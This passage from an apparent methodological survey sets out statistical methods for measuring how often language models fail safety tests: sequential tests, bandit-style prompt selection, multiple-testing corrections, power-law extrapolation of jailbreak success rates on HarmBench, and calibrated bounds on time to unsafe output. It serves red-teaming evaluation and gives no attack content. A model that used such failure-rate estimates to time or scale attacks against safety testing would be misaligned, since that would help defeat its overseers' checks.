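Kaufmann and colleagues derive a minimum for fixed confidence by comparing the real prompts with an imaginary set that has a different right answer. If δ is 5%, the method must give the real set's answer at least 95% of the time on the real set and at most 5% of the time on the imaginary one. Its results must therefore distinguish the two sets, and only trials on prompts whose rates differ between them provide evidence. This gives the inequality

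Σ E[N_i] kl(θ_i, θ′_i) ≥ kl(95%, 5%) = 2.65,

where E[N_i] is the expected number of trials on prompt i, θ_i is its real rate and θ′_i is its imaginary rate. The inequality holds for every imaginary set with a different answer, so the one that is hardest to rule out determines the cost.

Suppose the evaluator wants to show that a prompt with θ = 5% is above a limit of 1%. The imaginary prompt has a rate of 1%, and each trial provides kl(5%, 1%) = 0.0413 of evidence on average. The minimum is therefore 2.65/0.0413, or about 64 trials, the same as the minimum for the SPRT.

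Now suppose the evaluator wants to know which of two prompts fails more often, and their failure rates are 5% and 4%. The hardest alternative to rule out has both rates near 4.49%, with the second prompt failing very slightly more often. Each of these rates is only about half a percentage point from the true one, so each trial provides only 0.00029 of evidence. The evaluator therefore needs at least about 9,100 trials in total, split almost equally between the prompts.

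Answering the second question takes over 100 times as many trials as answering the first. The extra trials are rarely worthwhile, since a developer would want to fix the failures on both prompts. A failure-rate limit is usually the better goal unless the evaluator needs to identify the worst prompt.

Some of the trials are needed only because the evaluator doesn't know the size of the difference. An evaluator who knew that the rates were 5% and 4%, but not which prompt had which, could use an SPRT and finish in about 2,300 trials on average. Without that knowledge, the evaluator needs a method that is also reliable when the rates are 4.51% and 4.49%, which requires stronger evidence before stopping.

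A fixed budget caps the number of trials but gives a weaker guarantee. If the evaluator runs 2,325 trials on each of two prompts and picks the one with more failures, the choice is wrong about 5% of the time when the true failure rates are 5% and 4%, and about 21% of the time when they are 5% and 4.5%.

### Eliminating prompts one by one

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple fixed-confidence algorithm called Successive Elimination:

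1. Run one trial on every remaining prompt.
2. Calculate each prompt's observed failure rate and the margin α_t = √(ln(cKt²/δ)/t), where K is the number of prompts at the start, t is the number of trials so far on each remaining prompt, and c is a constant above 4.
3. Remove every prompt whose observed rate is at least 2α_t below the highest one.
4. Repeat until one prompt remains.

If every observed rate stays within α_t of the true rate, the worst prompt's observed rate can never trail another prompt's by 2α_t, so the algorithm never removes the worst prompt. The proof adds up the chances, over all prompts and rounds, that an observed rate differs from the true rate by more than α_t. The K in the margin α_t accounts for the number of prompts, and the t² accounts for checking after every round.

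The guarantee is correct, but the margin is far too wide for low failure rates. Suppose one prompt out of ten has θ = 5% and the other nine have θ = 1%. With δ = 5% and c = 5, the margin becomes small enough to remove the nine only after about 73,000 trials on each. The margin is this wide because of Hoeffding's inequality, which also made the margin in Mohandas's stopping rule too wide.

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, use a measure of evidence that suits pass-fail data. To compare prompts a and b, they calculate

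Z = N_a kl(r_a, r) + N_b kl(r_b, r),

where r_a and r_b are the observed rates and r is the rate from pooling both prompts' trials. Z is large when a single shared rate explains the results poorly. An algorithm can remove the better prompt of a pair once Z exceeds ln(2T(K − 1)/δ), where T is the total number of trials. In the example, Z grows by about 0.015 per round, so this rule removes the nine prompts after about 1,000 trials on each instead of 73,000.

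Any elimination rule of this kind has trouble when two prompts tie for the highest failure rate, because neither rate ever falls clearly below the other. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore also consider a looser goal, finding any prompt whose failure rate is within ε of the highest. Evaluators will often want this version, because rewordings of the same request may well have nearly the same failure rate.

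Audibert and colleagues propose Successive Rejects for a fixed budget of trials. It divides the budget for K prompts into K − 1 phases. In each phase, it tests every remaining prompt the same number of times, then drops the one with the lowest observed failure rate. With ten prompts and 2,000 trials, it drops the first prompt after each has had 82 trials and the second after each remaining prompt has had 92, continuing until the last two have had 410 each.

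In the example, the 5% prompt has a 1.5% chance of passing its first 82 trials. If it does, several other prompts will probably have passed all of theirs too, and the algorithm breaks ties at random, so it drops the 5% prompt at this stage only about 0.3% of the time. The published guarantee is much weaker. For 2,000 trials, its bound on the chance of error is above 1, and the bound falls to 5% only at about 103,000 trials.

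All of these methods assume that each prompt's failure rate stays fixed, as Lyu and Xu (2026) point out in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*. An adversary who controls the early results can fool a rule that eliminates prompts early, as Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) warn in *Best of both worlds*.

### Tracking the best proportions

Elimination tests all remaining prompts equally often, which is not always the most efficient way to divide the trials. Garivier and Kaufmann calculate the most efficient division by finding the proportions that make the hardest alternative as easy as possible to rule out. In the ten-prompt example, the worst prompt should get about 21% of the trials and each of the others about 9%. It gets more because it is part of every comparison.

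These proportions depend on the true rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. Their algorithm, Track-and-Stop, therefore re-estimates them after every trial:

1. Calculate the observed failure rate of every prompt, and the proportions that would be best if those rates were true.
2. If any prompt has had fewer than √T − K/2 trials, test the least-tested prompt next.
3. Otherwise, test the prompt that is furthest below its target number of trials.
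4. Calculate Z between the prompt with the highest observed rate and each of the others. Stop when the smallest of these values exceeds ln(2T(K − 1)/δ), and name the leading prompt.

Step 2 keeps the algorithm from dropping a prompt that has no early failures, which can happen with Neyman allocation after a pilot. But with 100 prompts, it guarantees each one only about 49 of the first 10,000 trials, and a prompt with θ = 5% passes all 49 about 8% of the time.

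Garivier and Kaufmann prove that the method's average number of trials approaches the theoretical minimum as δ approaches zero. They also compare the method with two elimination rules in simulations with δ = 10%.

| Average number of trials | Rates of 50%, 45%, 43% and 40% | Rates of 30%, 21%, 20%, 19% and 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Elimination using Z | 4,516 | 3,078 |
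| Elimination using separate intervals for each arm | 9,590 | 3,334 |

With four arms, using Z accounted for most of the reduction in trials, and tracking the proportions cut the remaining trials by only 10%. With five arms, tracking cut the remaining trials by more than half.

The possible gain in the ten-prompt example is small. The minimum is about 1,560 trials with the best proportions and about 1,770 with equal ones, a difference of 12%. With 99 prompts at 1% instead of nine, the minimums are about 12,400 and 17,700, a difference of 30%. An evaluator who can run many trials in parallel may reasonably prefer elimination, which is simpler and requires checking the results only at the end of each batch.

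### Sorting prompts by a limit

When the goal is to find every prompt above a limit, trials are most useful on the prompts closest to it. Locatelli and colleagues propose a fixed-budget rule called APT, which tests every prompt once and then always tests the prompt with the smallest value of

√N_i × (|r_i − limit| + ε),

where N_i is the number of trials so far, r_i is the observed rate and ε is a tolerance within which mistakes don't matter. A small value means that the prompt is close to the limit, or has had few trials, or both.

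Suppose the limit is 5% and ε is 1%. A prompt with five failures in ten trials scores 1.45, one with no failures in 100 trials scores 0.6, and one with four failures in 100 trials scores 0.2. The last prompt gets the next trial because it has the lowest score. To use this rule, the evaluator doesn't need to estimate how hard the problem is, and can stop at any time and classify each prompt by its observed failure rate.

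Locatelli and colleagues prove that the rule is optimal up to constants, but even with a long test, the budget in their guarantee can be nearly 200 times the minimum they prove for any method. The rule also does not account for pass-fail results varying less at low rates. With a limit of 1% and ε = 0, its target allocation gives a prompt with θ = 0.1% about 100 times as many trials as one with θ = 10%. By KL divergence, a ratio of about 21 would give equal evidence about both.

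A developer may want to start repairs before every prompt has been classified. *Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) studies algorithms that report each prompt as soon as they establish that its failure rate is above the limit. At every step, such an algorithm must choose between continuing to test a prompt that seems to be above the limit and trying another that might be easier to confirm.

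Their algorithm, HDoC, chooses the prompt with the highest value of r_i + √(ln T/(2N_i)). The second term gives prompts with few trials another chance. A separate and stricter margin decides when to report a prompt, so the choice of where to test next doesn't affect the error guarantee. For small δ, finding the first λ bad prompts takes a number of trials roughly proportional to

λ ln(1/δ) + (K − λ) ln ln(1/δ).

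The prompts the algorithm doesn't report therefore need relatively few trials when δ is tiny. The advantage is much smaller at δ = 5%, where ln(1/δ) is 3.0 and ln ln(1/δ) is 1.1.

The minimum of 64 trials for showing that a 5% prompt is above a 1% limit also excludes the trials needed to find that prompt. Suppose one of 100 prompts has θ = 5% and the rest have θ = 1%. If an evaluator runs every prompt once per round, the bad prompt first fails in round 20 on average. By then the test has used about 2,000 trials, and the other prompts have produced about 20 failures.

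### Checking whether any prompt is bad

Sometimes the evaluator only needs to know whether any prompt fails too often, for example to decide whether a model is ready for release. *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem* (Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues, 2019) shows that the evaluator can answer yes after finding one such prompt, but has to rule out every prompt to answer no.

This difference affects how strict each verdict must be. Suppose the evaluator tests 100 prompts and wants at most a 5% chance of a wrong answer. If all the prompts are good, a false alarm on any of them gives the wrong answer, so each prompt's false-alarm rate must be at most 5%/100 = 0.05%. But if one prompt is bad, the evaluator can wrongly answer no only by clearing that prompt, so a false-clearance rate of 5% per prompt is low enough, however many prompts there are.

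Suppose 100 prompts each have θ = 1%, and the SPRT is used to test 1% against 5% on each. By Wald's formula, this takes about 12,100 trials in total with these unequal error rates, compared with about 30,700 if both rates are 0.05%.

Tabata and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their confidence bounds. In their simulations, these bounds reached a decision on an arm about twice as fast as the conventional bounds when the arm's rate was midway between the two thresholds. But their bounds also use Hoeffding's inequality, so with thresholds of 1% and 5% and 100 prompts, clearing a prompt that never fails would take about 2,620 trials, compared with 73 for an SPRT with the same asymmetry.

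### The worst results are partly luck

After a search, the prompts with the highest observed failure rates include some whose rates are high by chance. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials on each of 1,000 prompts, and every prompt has θ = 1%. The chance of two or more failures in 20 trials is 1.7%, so about 17 prompts will have an observed failure rate of 10% or more. The chance of three or more is 0.1%, so about one prompt will have an observed rate of 15% or more. A report that listed the worst prompts with their observed rates would describe differences that don't exist.

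Some of Larsen's figures have this problem. For 454 pairs of prompt and model, at least one of 20 responses was compliant, and Larsen estimated these pairs' compliance rates from the same 20 responses. For pairs with only one compliant response, the observed rate of 5% is probably too high on average.

The evaluator can fix this by retesting the suspicious prompts and judging them only on the new trials. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 prompts have θ = 1% and ten have θ = 10%. The evaluator selects every prompt with at least two failures in 20 trials, runs 100 new trials on each, and flags those with at least six new failures.

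| Expected number of prompts | θ = 1% | θ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 990 | 10 |
| At least two failures in 20 trials | 16.7 | 6.1 |
| Also at least six failures in 100 new trials | 0.01 | 5.7 |

The retest adds only about 2,300 trials to the original 20,000 and removes almost all the false suspects, but it can't find the four bad prompts that the first stage missed. Selecting every prompt with at least one failure would miss only about one of the ten bad prompts, but it would require retesting about 189 prompts, which would take nearly 19,000 trials.

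Combining the old and new trials would bring back some of the bias. A prompt with θ = 1% that had two failures in its first 20 trials will have one failure in the next 100 on average. The new trials alone give an average estimate of 1%, while all 120 give 2.5%.

### Averages from adaptive tests

Adaptive sampling can also bias the average for a prompt that the evaluator didn't select for its high rate. As Audibert and colleagues explain, if an algorithm stops sampling an arm after unusually low early results, the estimate stays too low. If the early results are unusually high, the algorithm samples the arm more, and the extra trials pull the estimate back towards the true rate.

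A simple rule shows the size of the effect. The evaluator runs 20 trials on a prompt, stops if none fail, and otherwise runs 80 more.

| True θ | Average observed rate over all runs | Average observed rate when the prompt got 80 more trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 9.0% | 10.3% |

The observed rate is too low over all runs, at about a third of the true value for a prompt with θ = 1%, and too high among the runs that continued. The 80 later trials alone would give the right average in every row.

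A sequential test can exaggerate the rate even more. The SPRT for 1% against 5% flags a prompt that fails twice in its first eight trials, so the observed rate at that point is at least 25%, even if θ is 5%. The test's error guarantee applies to the flag, but the observed rate is not a good estimate of θ. An evaluator who wants to report how often a flagged prompt fails should run a fixed number of new trials on that prompt.

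Confidence sequences remain valid under adaptive sampling because they cover the true rate at every number of trials at once. If an algorithm stops testing a prompt after 20 passes, the interval at trial 20 is still valid, though very wide. However, with a 95% confidence sequence for each of 1,000 prompts, up to 50 sequences can miss the true rate on average, and those for the prompts that look worst are especially likely to be among them. An evaluator who selects prompts by their results therefore has to adjust the intervals for the number of prompts.

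### Testing many prompts at once

The right correction depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. An evaluator who claims only that every prompt in the set is within the limit needs no correction, because of the asymmetry that Tabata and colleagues use.

A list of cleared prompts is different because the evaluator decides whether to clear each prompt separately, and the 5% error rate applies to each decision. To keep the chance of any false clearance below 5%, the evaluator can divide the 5% by the number of prompts (the Bonferroni correction). With 1,000 prompts, the error rate for each is 0.005%.

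For the betting test, this means raising the threshold for the bettor's wealth from 20 to 20,000. With a limit of 5% and a bet on 1%, a prompt with no failures clears after 241 trials instead of 73. The number of trials needed grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of prompts.

The Bonferroni correction is more damaging when the number of trials is fixed and small. In the example with ten bad prompts out of 1,000, if the evaluator uses only the first 20 trials and applies the correction to the flags, a prompt needs four failures to be flagged. On average, only 1.3 of the ten bad prompts have that many. The retest finds 5.7 of them, using about 11% more trials. It can be less strict because it corrects only for the 23 or so prompts in the second stage, and the new trials are independent of the results that selected those prompts.

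A looser standard is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of listed prompts that don't belong on the list. With e-processes, the evaluator ranks the K prompts by wealth and lists the top k, where k is the largest number for which the top k all have wealth of at least K/(kα), and α is the permitted rate. Each wrongly listed prompt makes up 1/k of the list, which is at most α/K times its wealth. A prompt that doesn't belong has expected wealth of at most 1, and there are at most K such prompts, so the false discovery rate is at most α. This holds even if the results for different prompts are dependent.

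If 900 of the 1,000 prompts are good enough to clear, the threshold is 1,000/(900 × 0.05), or about 22. A prompt with no failures then needs 76 trials, only three more than with no correction. But the standard allows an average of 5% of the cleared prompts to be wrong, which is 45 of 900.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. If people will review the flagged prompts anyway, a 5% share of false alarms wastes little of their time. But 45 mistakes would be far too many in a list of prompts cleared of producing dangerous instructions, so the Bonferroni correction is worth the extra trials there.

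## Failures too rare to appear within the budget

The failure-rate limits in the examples so far were mostly 1% or 5%, but a widely used model may need a far lower limit. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that developers serve hundreds of millions of users a day. If a model fails once in a million queries, 100 million queries produce about 100 failures, but a test of 10,000 trials has a 99% chance of finding none.

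### What a run without failures can establish

Adaptive methods can't help before the first failure. Until then every result is a pass, so a stopping rule can only clear the prompt after a fixed number of straight passes. By the rule of three, clearing a prompt at a failure-rate limit of one in a million, with at most a 5% chance of false clearance, takes about three million trials. At the prices in Broadwater's study, that would cost about $250 for one prompt with short replies from a small model, while an agent task that costs $1 per run would cost $3 million.

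The same limit applies to dividing trials among prompts. While every trial passes, a bandit algorithm can use only the trial counts, so apart from any random choices it follows a schedule the evaluator could have written in advance. Showing that each of 100 prompts has a failure rate below one in a million therefore takes about 300 million trials. Three million trials, spread evenly over the 100 prompts, can bound the average failure rate at that level, but the upper bound for any single prompt is about one in 10,000.

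To learn about rare failures from fewer trials, the evaluator must assume a link between those failures and observable results. One option is to assume a shape for the distribution of θ across prompts and extrapolate from the prompts that do fail. Another is to learn from many prompts how to predict the time of a prompt's first failure from its text.

### The chance of at least one failure in N trials

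Extrapolation usually aims at the chance that a prompt fails at least once in N independent trials. For one prompt this is 1 − (1 − θ)^N, because the prompt has to pass every trial to avoid a failure. A prompt with θ of one in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million trials. For a set of M prompts, the average chance is

A(N) = 1 − (1/M) Σ (1 − θ_i)^N.

Papers on attacks call this quantity ASR@N (attack success rate at N attempts), and papers on mathematics and programming call it pass@k, where the event is a correct answer.

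When rates vary across prompts, putting the average θ into the formula for one prompt gives too high a figure. Suppose one prompt has θ = 0.01% and another has 1.99%, so the average is 1%.

| Attempts on one prompt | Chance of a failure using the average θ | Prompt at 0.01% | Prompt at 1.99% | True average A(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 18% | 9.2% |
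| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 87% | 44% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | 82% |

Extra attempts on the worse prompt soon add almost nothing, since it has almost certainly failed already, while the better prompt's chance of having failed rises slowly. The true average applies to a user who picks one of the two prompts and keeps sending it. A user who picks at random before every attempt faces a 1% chance of failure each time, so the calculation with the average θ is correct for them.

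Using each prompt's observed failure rate instead tends to underestimate the chance of failure. The prompt with a 0.01% failure rate passes all 100 trials 99% of the time, which gives an observed rate of zero and a prediction that it will never fail. The evaluator would therefore usually predict about a 50% chance of at least one failure in 10,000 attempts, when the true chance is 82%.

An evaluator who has run at least N trials on every prompt can estimate the chance of at least one failure in N trials without extrapolating. If k of n trials on a prompt failed, the standard estimate is 1 − C(n − k, N)/C(n, N), the chance that N trials picked at random from the n include a failure. One failure in 100 trials gives an estimate of 10% for N = 10. The formula is undefined when N is greater than n.

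### Extrapolating from the spread of failure rates

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER for predicting A(N) from far fewer than N trials per prompt. It assumes that the prompts' failure rates follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1)(1 − θ)^(b − 1). The average rate is a/(a + b), and a smaller a means that more prompts have failure rates close to zero.

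The evaluator runs n trials on each prompt and counts the failures. Under the assumption, the probability of k failures on a prompt is

P(k) = C(n, k) B(a + k, b + n − k)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density add up to 1. A computer finds the a and b that make the observed counts most probable. Prompts without failures contribute P(0) to this calculation, so the method never has to treat their rates as zero.

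The fitted distribution then gives the share of prompts that would pass N trials in a row. Multiplying the Beta density by (1 − θ)^N adds N to b, so the share is B(a, b + N)/B(a, b). For large N this is approximately

1 − A(N) ≈ [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] N^(−a),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of prompts that haven't failed yet therefore shrinks as a power of N. With a = 0.4, ten times as many attempts always leave about 40% of the previously unbroken prompts unbroken. With b = 4 as well, the average failure rate is 9.1%, and the predictions are as follows.

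| Attempts per prompt | A(N) from Beta(0.4, 4) | Using only the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 96% | over 99.99% |

For any single prompt, the chance of passing all N trials falls exponentially with N, much faster than a power of N. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attribute the slower decline of the average across prompts to those with θ near zero, the left tail of the distribution. After N trials, nearly all prompts with θ well above 1/N have failed at least once, and most of the remaining ones have rates below about 1/N. If θ follows a Beta distribution, the share of prompts with rates that low is roughly proportional to (1/N)^a.

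The exponent a can matter more than the failure rate on one attempt. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods on GPT-4.1 mini. The method that succeeded less often on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Its fitted a was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the other, so its share of unbroken prompts shrank faster.

SABER's preferred version uses the fit only for a and starts from the observed share of prompts with at least one failure in n trials:

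A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) (n/N)^a.

If 70% of prompts fail at least once in 100 trials and a is 0.4, the predicted share for 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.3 × 0.398, or 88%.

#### How accurate the predictions were

Feng and colleagues tested 159 HarmBench prompts with three attack methods, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two automatic judges, which makes 12 combinations. They collected 10,000 trials per prompt to establish the true values, then predicted A(1,000) from 100 of those trials. The average absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the method that uses each prompt's observed rate.

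The largest error was 6 points, for a combination where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The paper reports this tendency to underestimate, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test. An evaluator should therefore treat the prediction as a central estimate that may be slightly low, not as an upper bound.

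The failures in the test were also not rare. According to the fitted parameters, the average failure rate per attempt ranged from about 3% to 68%, and the true A(1,000) was above 72% in every combination. The results therefore support extrapolating by a factor of ten for a model that fails often, but they provide little evidence about a model that fails on only a few prompts. The method can't be used when the sample contains no failures, because the most probable fit then puts every θ at zero and the prediction for any number of attempts is also zero.

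Seeing a few failures is not much more informative than seeing none. Suppose only 5% of the 159 prompts, or about eight, fail at least once in 100 trials. The evaluator must then estimate a mainly from those eight. The formula predicts that about 13% of prompts will fail within a million attempts if a is 0.01, and about 40% if a is 0.05.

#### How many trials per prompt the fit needs

One trial per prompt cannot be used to estimate a, however many prompts there are, because it reveals only the average a/(a + b). In a calculation with a = 0.4, b = 4 and 10,000 trials in total, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely with about 10 trials on each of 1,000 prompts. On HarmBench with roughly 800 trials per combination, 10 trials on each of 80 prompts gave an average error of 2.98 points, compared with 3.42 for 5 trials on each of 159 prompts and 3.46 for 20 trials on each of 40. With ten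 times the budget, the average errors of the three divisions differed by only about 0.1 points.

Kazdan and colleagues fit the same distribution but run more trials on the prompts that fail least often. Each new trial goes to the prompt with the fewest failures so far or, if several are tied, to the one with the fewest trials. This choice depends only on past results, so the fit remains valid for the same reason that a stopping rule doesn't change a Bayesian posterior.

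The reason for concentrating on low rates comes from a calculation like Neyman's. If the evaluator knew every θ and wanted to estimate A(N) from observed rates, the best number of trials on each prompt would be proportional to

√(θ(1 − θ)^(2N − 1)).

For N = 1 this is Neyman allocation, which gives the most trials to prompts that fail half the time. For larger N, the allocation peaks at a failure rate of θ = 1/(2N). At N = 1,000, it gives the most trials to prompts that fail once in 2,000 attempts and almost none to prompts that fail half the time.

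Kazdan and colleagues' method predicted the true curves better than two earlier methods on harmful requests, mathematics problems and programming problems. One of the earlier methods, which fits a straight line to the logarithms, often predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues could not separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from that of the better fit on these data, but in simulations adaptive sampling helped greatly when most prompts failed often and one had a failure rate of 0.01%. The rule would handle a prompt that never fails poorly, giving it all remaining trials once every other prompt had failed at least once. If many prompts have no failures, the rule takes turns among them.

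#### What the left tail assumes

A prediction for a million attempts depends on how many prompts have failure rates near one in a million. A hundred trials per prompt give almost no information about that, so the prediction rests on assuming that the Beta curve continues down to zero. Suppose there are two versions of a prompt set. Half the prompts have θ = 10% in both versions, and the other half have θ = 0 in the first and θ = 0.001% in the second. A prompt with θ = 0.001% has a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in 100 trials, so the two versions usually produce the same results. After a million attempts, half the prompts have failed in the first version and almost all in the second. No statistical method can be used to determine which prediction is right from the counts alone.

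Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of prompts never fail (θ is exactly zero), so A(N) levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. This is useful if the evaluator has an independent reason to believe that some prompts can't fail, such as a filter that blocks them. Otherwise, π is hard to estimate, because a prompt with a very low failure rate looks the same as one with a rate of zero.

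Checking the fit against the data helps only with the visible part of the distribution. The Beta assumption passed statistical checks at the 5% level in nine of the 12 combinations. The three that failed included the one with the 6-point error, but the other two had errors of only 0.5 and 2.3 points. SABER's confidence interval has the same limitation, since it covers random error in *a* and assumes that the Beta shape is right.

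The tail also appears to differ between models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, an earlier small model from Meta, lacked the kind of tail that produces a power law, and its average results under repeated attempts did not follow one.

Even when a power law is real, its exponent can change as the number of attempts, N, grows. Kazdan and colleagues describe a curve with two terms, in which a large, quickly shrinking term hides a small, slowly shrinking one. For example, the share of unbroken prompts could be 0.99/N^0.5 + 0.01/N^0.05. At 100 attempts the share is 10.7%, almost all from the first term. Extrapolating at that term's rate gives about 0.1% at a million attempts, but the true share is 0.6%, so in this case the error makes the model look worse than it is.

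Testing these assumptions directly takes many attempts. Kazdan and colleagues estimated their true values from 10,000 attempts per prompt, which they say is too few to measure rates below about 0.01%. A failure rate of one in a million is about 100 times lower than that, so they could not check an extrapolation to it.

### Bounding the time of the first failure

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) does not assume a distribution for θ. It defines T as the number of the trial on which a prompt first fails, and predicts a lower bound L on T from the prompt's text. A target coverage of 90% means that a new prompt from the same population has a 90% probability of not failing before trial L.

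If trials are independent, L is closely related to θ. A prompt with θ = 0.1% first fails on trial 1,000 on average, but it has a 10% chance of failing within about 105 trials, so the ideal 90% bound is about 105. For a prompt with θ of one in a million, the bound is about 105,000.

The evaluator often stops before the first failure. If a prompt passes all C trials in its budget, the evaluator learns only that T is greater than C. Statisticians call such a result censored and have long dealt with it in medical studies that end while some patients are still alive. Dropping the censored prompts would make failures look more frequent than they are, and treating C as the time of failure would make them look earlier.

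The method handles censoring in two stages:

1. Train a model on one group of prompts to predict quantiles of T from the text. For example, its 5% quantile for a prompt is the trial before which it predicts a 5% chance of failure.
2. Test a separate group of prompts, and estimate how often the first failure comes before each predicted quantile. Choose the highest quantile level for which this happens at most 10% of the time, and for every lower level too, and use that quantile as L for new prompts.

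The second stage, called calibration, corrects for a poor prediction model. If first failures come before the predicted 10% quantile in 20% of cases, the evaluator might have to use the predicted 4% quantile to get 90% coverage. A poor model makes the bounds less informative, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

#### Dividing the calibration budget

To check a predicted quantile of 500, the evaluator has to be prepared to run 500 trials on that prompt. Stopping at 300 without a failure doesn't show whether the first failure would come within 500 trials, and trials beyond 500 add nothing to the check. Davidov and colleagues therefore select calibration prompts at random and give each selected prompt enough trials to reach a chosen quantile, such as the predicted 20% quantile. The other prompts get no trials. A prompt selected with probability π counts as 1/π prompts in the estimate.

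Large weights make the estimate noisy, so the method chooses π to minimize the average of 1/π within the budget. If a prompt needs f trials, the best π is proportional to 1/√f, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if one prompt needs 100 trials, another needs 10,000, and the budget allows an average of 200 per prompt, the first prompt's π should be ten times the second's.

| | Equal expected trials | Optimized allocation |
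|---|---|---|
| Chance of testing the 100-trial prompt | 100% | 18% |
| Chance of testing the 10,000-trial prompt | 1% | 1.8% |
| Weight of the 10,000-trial prompt if tested | 100 | 55 |
| Average weight | 50.5 | 30.25 |

The method also caps f at a maximum M, which keeps any weight from becoming too large. But L can't exceed M either, so the cap limits how rare a failure the method can address.

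#### What the experiments found

On simulated data, where 90% of prompts had high failure rates, the optimized method kept coverage close to 90% at every budget and varied less between runs than the alternatives. Choosing each prompt's budget at random, without regard to its text, gave coverage far below 90% when the budget was small.

The test on real data used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for measuring toxic text, and Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta. An automatic classifier judged whether each continuation was toxic. The optimized method again achieved close to 90% coverage at all budgets, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. Without calibration, the predictions were too cautious.

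This took about 30 million responses, mostly because the training stage used 500 responses for each of roughly 50,000 prompts. The caps on L were all below 2,400 trials. With independent trials, an ideal 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to a failure rate of about one in 23,000, so the experiment didn't reach failure rates near one in a million. Generating that many responses makes sense for an evaluator who will apply the trained model to many new prompts, but not for one who only wants to clear a few hundred.

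The formal guarantee is weaker than the observed coverage. With probability 1 − δ, coverage is at least the target minus

√((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ)/m),

where m is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With about 19,900 calibration prompts, as in the real test, δ = 5% and γ = 10, the deduction is about 18 points. A target of 90% then guarantees only 72%.

#### What the guarantee trades away

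The guarantee holds under any dependence between trials on the same prompt, because calibration uses only the trial on which each prompt first failed. Earlier responses can therefore influence later ones, as they might when a user asks a chatbot to try again. The SPRT and the betting tests, however, require the probability of a failure on the next trial, given the earlier ones, if θ is at the limit.

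In exchange, the method requires two conditions that those tests don't. First, the prompts must be independent draws from one population, and new prompts must come from the same population. Second, the evaluator must set each prompt's budget without using that prompt's outcomes. The budget can depend on the prompt's text, and the evaluator can stop at the first failure but can't extend the budget because a response was nearly unsafe.

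Coverage is also an average over prompts. If 10% of prompts fail on the first trial and the rest never fail, a bound of a million trials for every prompt has exactly 90% coverage, even though it is badly wrong for the 10% that fail. Davidov and colleagues warn that an evaluator can't select the prompts with the highest bounds and assume 90% coverage within that group. The method is therefore suitable for setting general usage limits or deciding which prompts need closer checks, but a high bound is not enough to clear an individual prompt.

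### Budgets that respond to results

*How many iterations to jailbreak?* (2026), by Feldman and Romano of the same group, addresses dynamic budget allocation for multi-turn conversations. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026), a later paper by Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, partly relaxes the condition on budgets. Tasks arrive one at a time, and the budget for each can depend on the results of all earlier tasks. But given those results and what is known before the evaluator sets the budget, the budget must still be independent of when the current task will succeed or fail.

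PROBE, a method from Maor Lotan and colleagues, predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an agent needs to complete a task, and adjusts later bounds after each result. The guarantee concerns how often the bounds hold on average over the sequence of tasks, so the tasks don't have to come from one unchanging population. In tests on software repairs and document searches, PROBE's coverage stayed close to its 90% target, and its bounds were tighter than those of a simpler calibrated method. Lotan and colleagues suggest using the same approach to bound the time to unsafe behaviour, but their experiments measured only the time to success.

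An evaluator can in principle change the budget during a run if they record the probability of every decision to continue. For example, they could always continue after a response that came close to being unsafe, and continue with a probability of 90% after any other. A run that reached its tenth trial after five of these 90% decisions would then count as 1/0.9^5, or about 1.7 runs. The weights correct for the runs that stopped early, as long as the probability of continuing never falls to zero before the quantile the evaluator wants to check.

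This kind of adaptation needs more information than pass or fail. Until the first failure, a run contains only passes, so a rule that ignores the content of the responses has no basis for adapting.

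## When trials are correlated

Most of the methods so far assume that trials on a prompt are independent. One exception is Davidov and colleagues' bound on the time of the first failure, which allows any dependence within a prompt. Independence is a reasonable assumption when the evaluator sends each request in a new session to an unchanged model, with the same context and fresh random numbers. Evaluations can easily break one of these conditions, and the trials then provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

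### How trials become dependent

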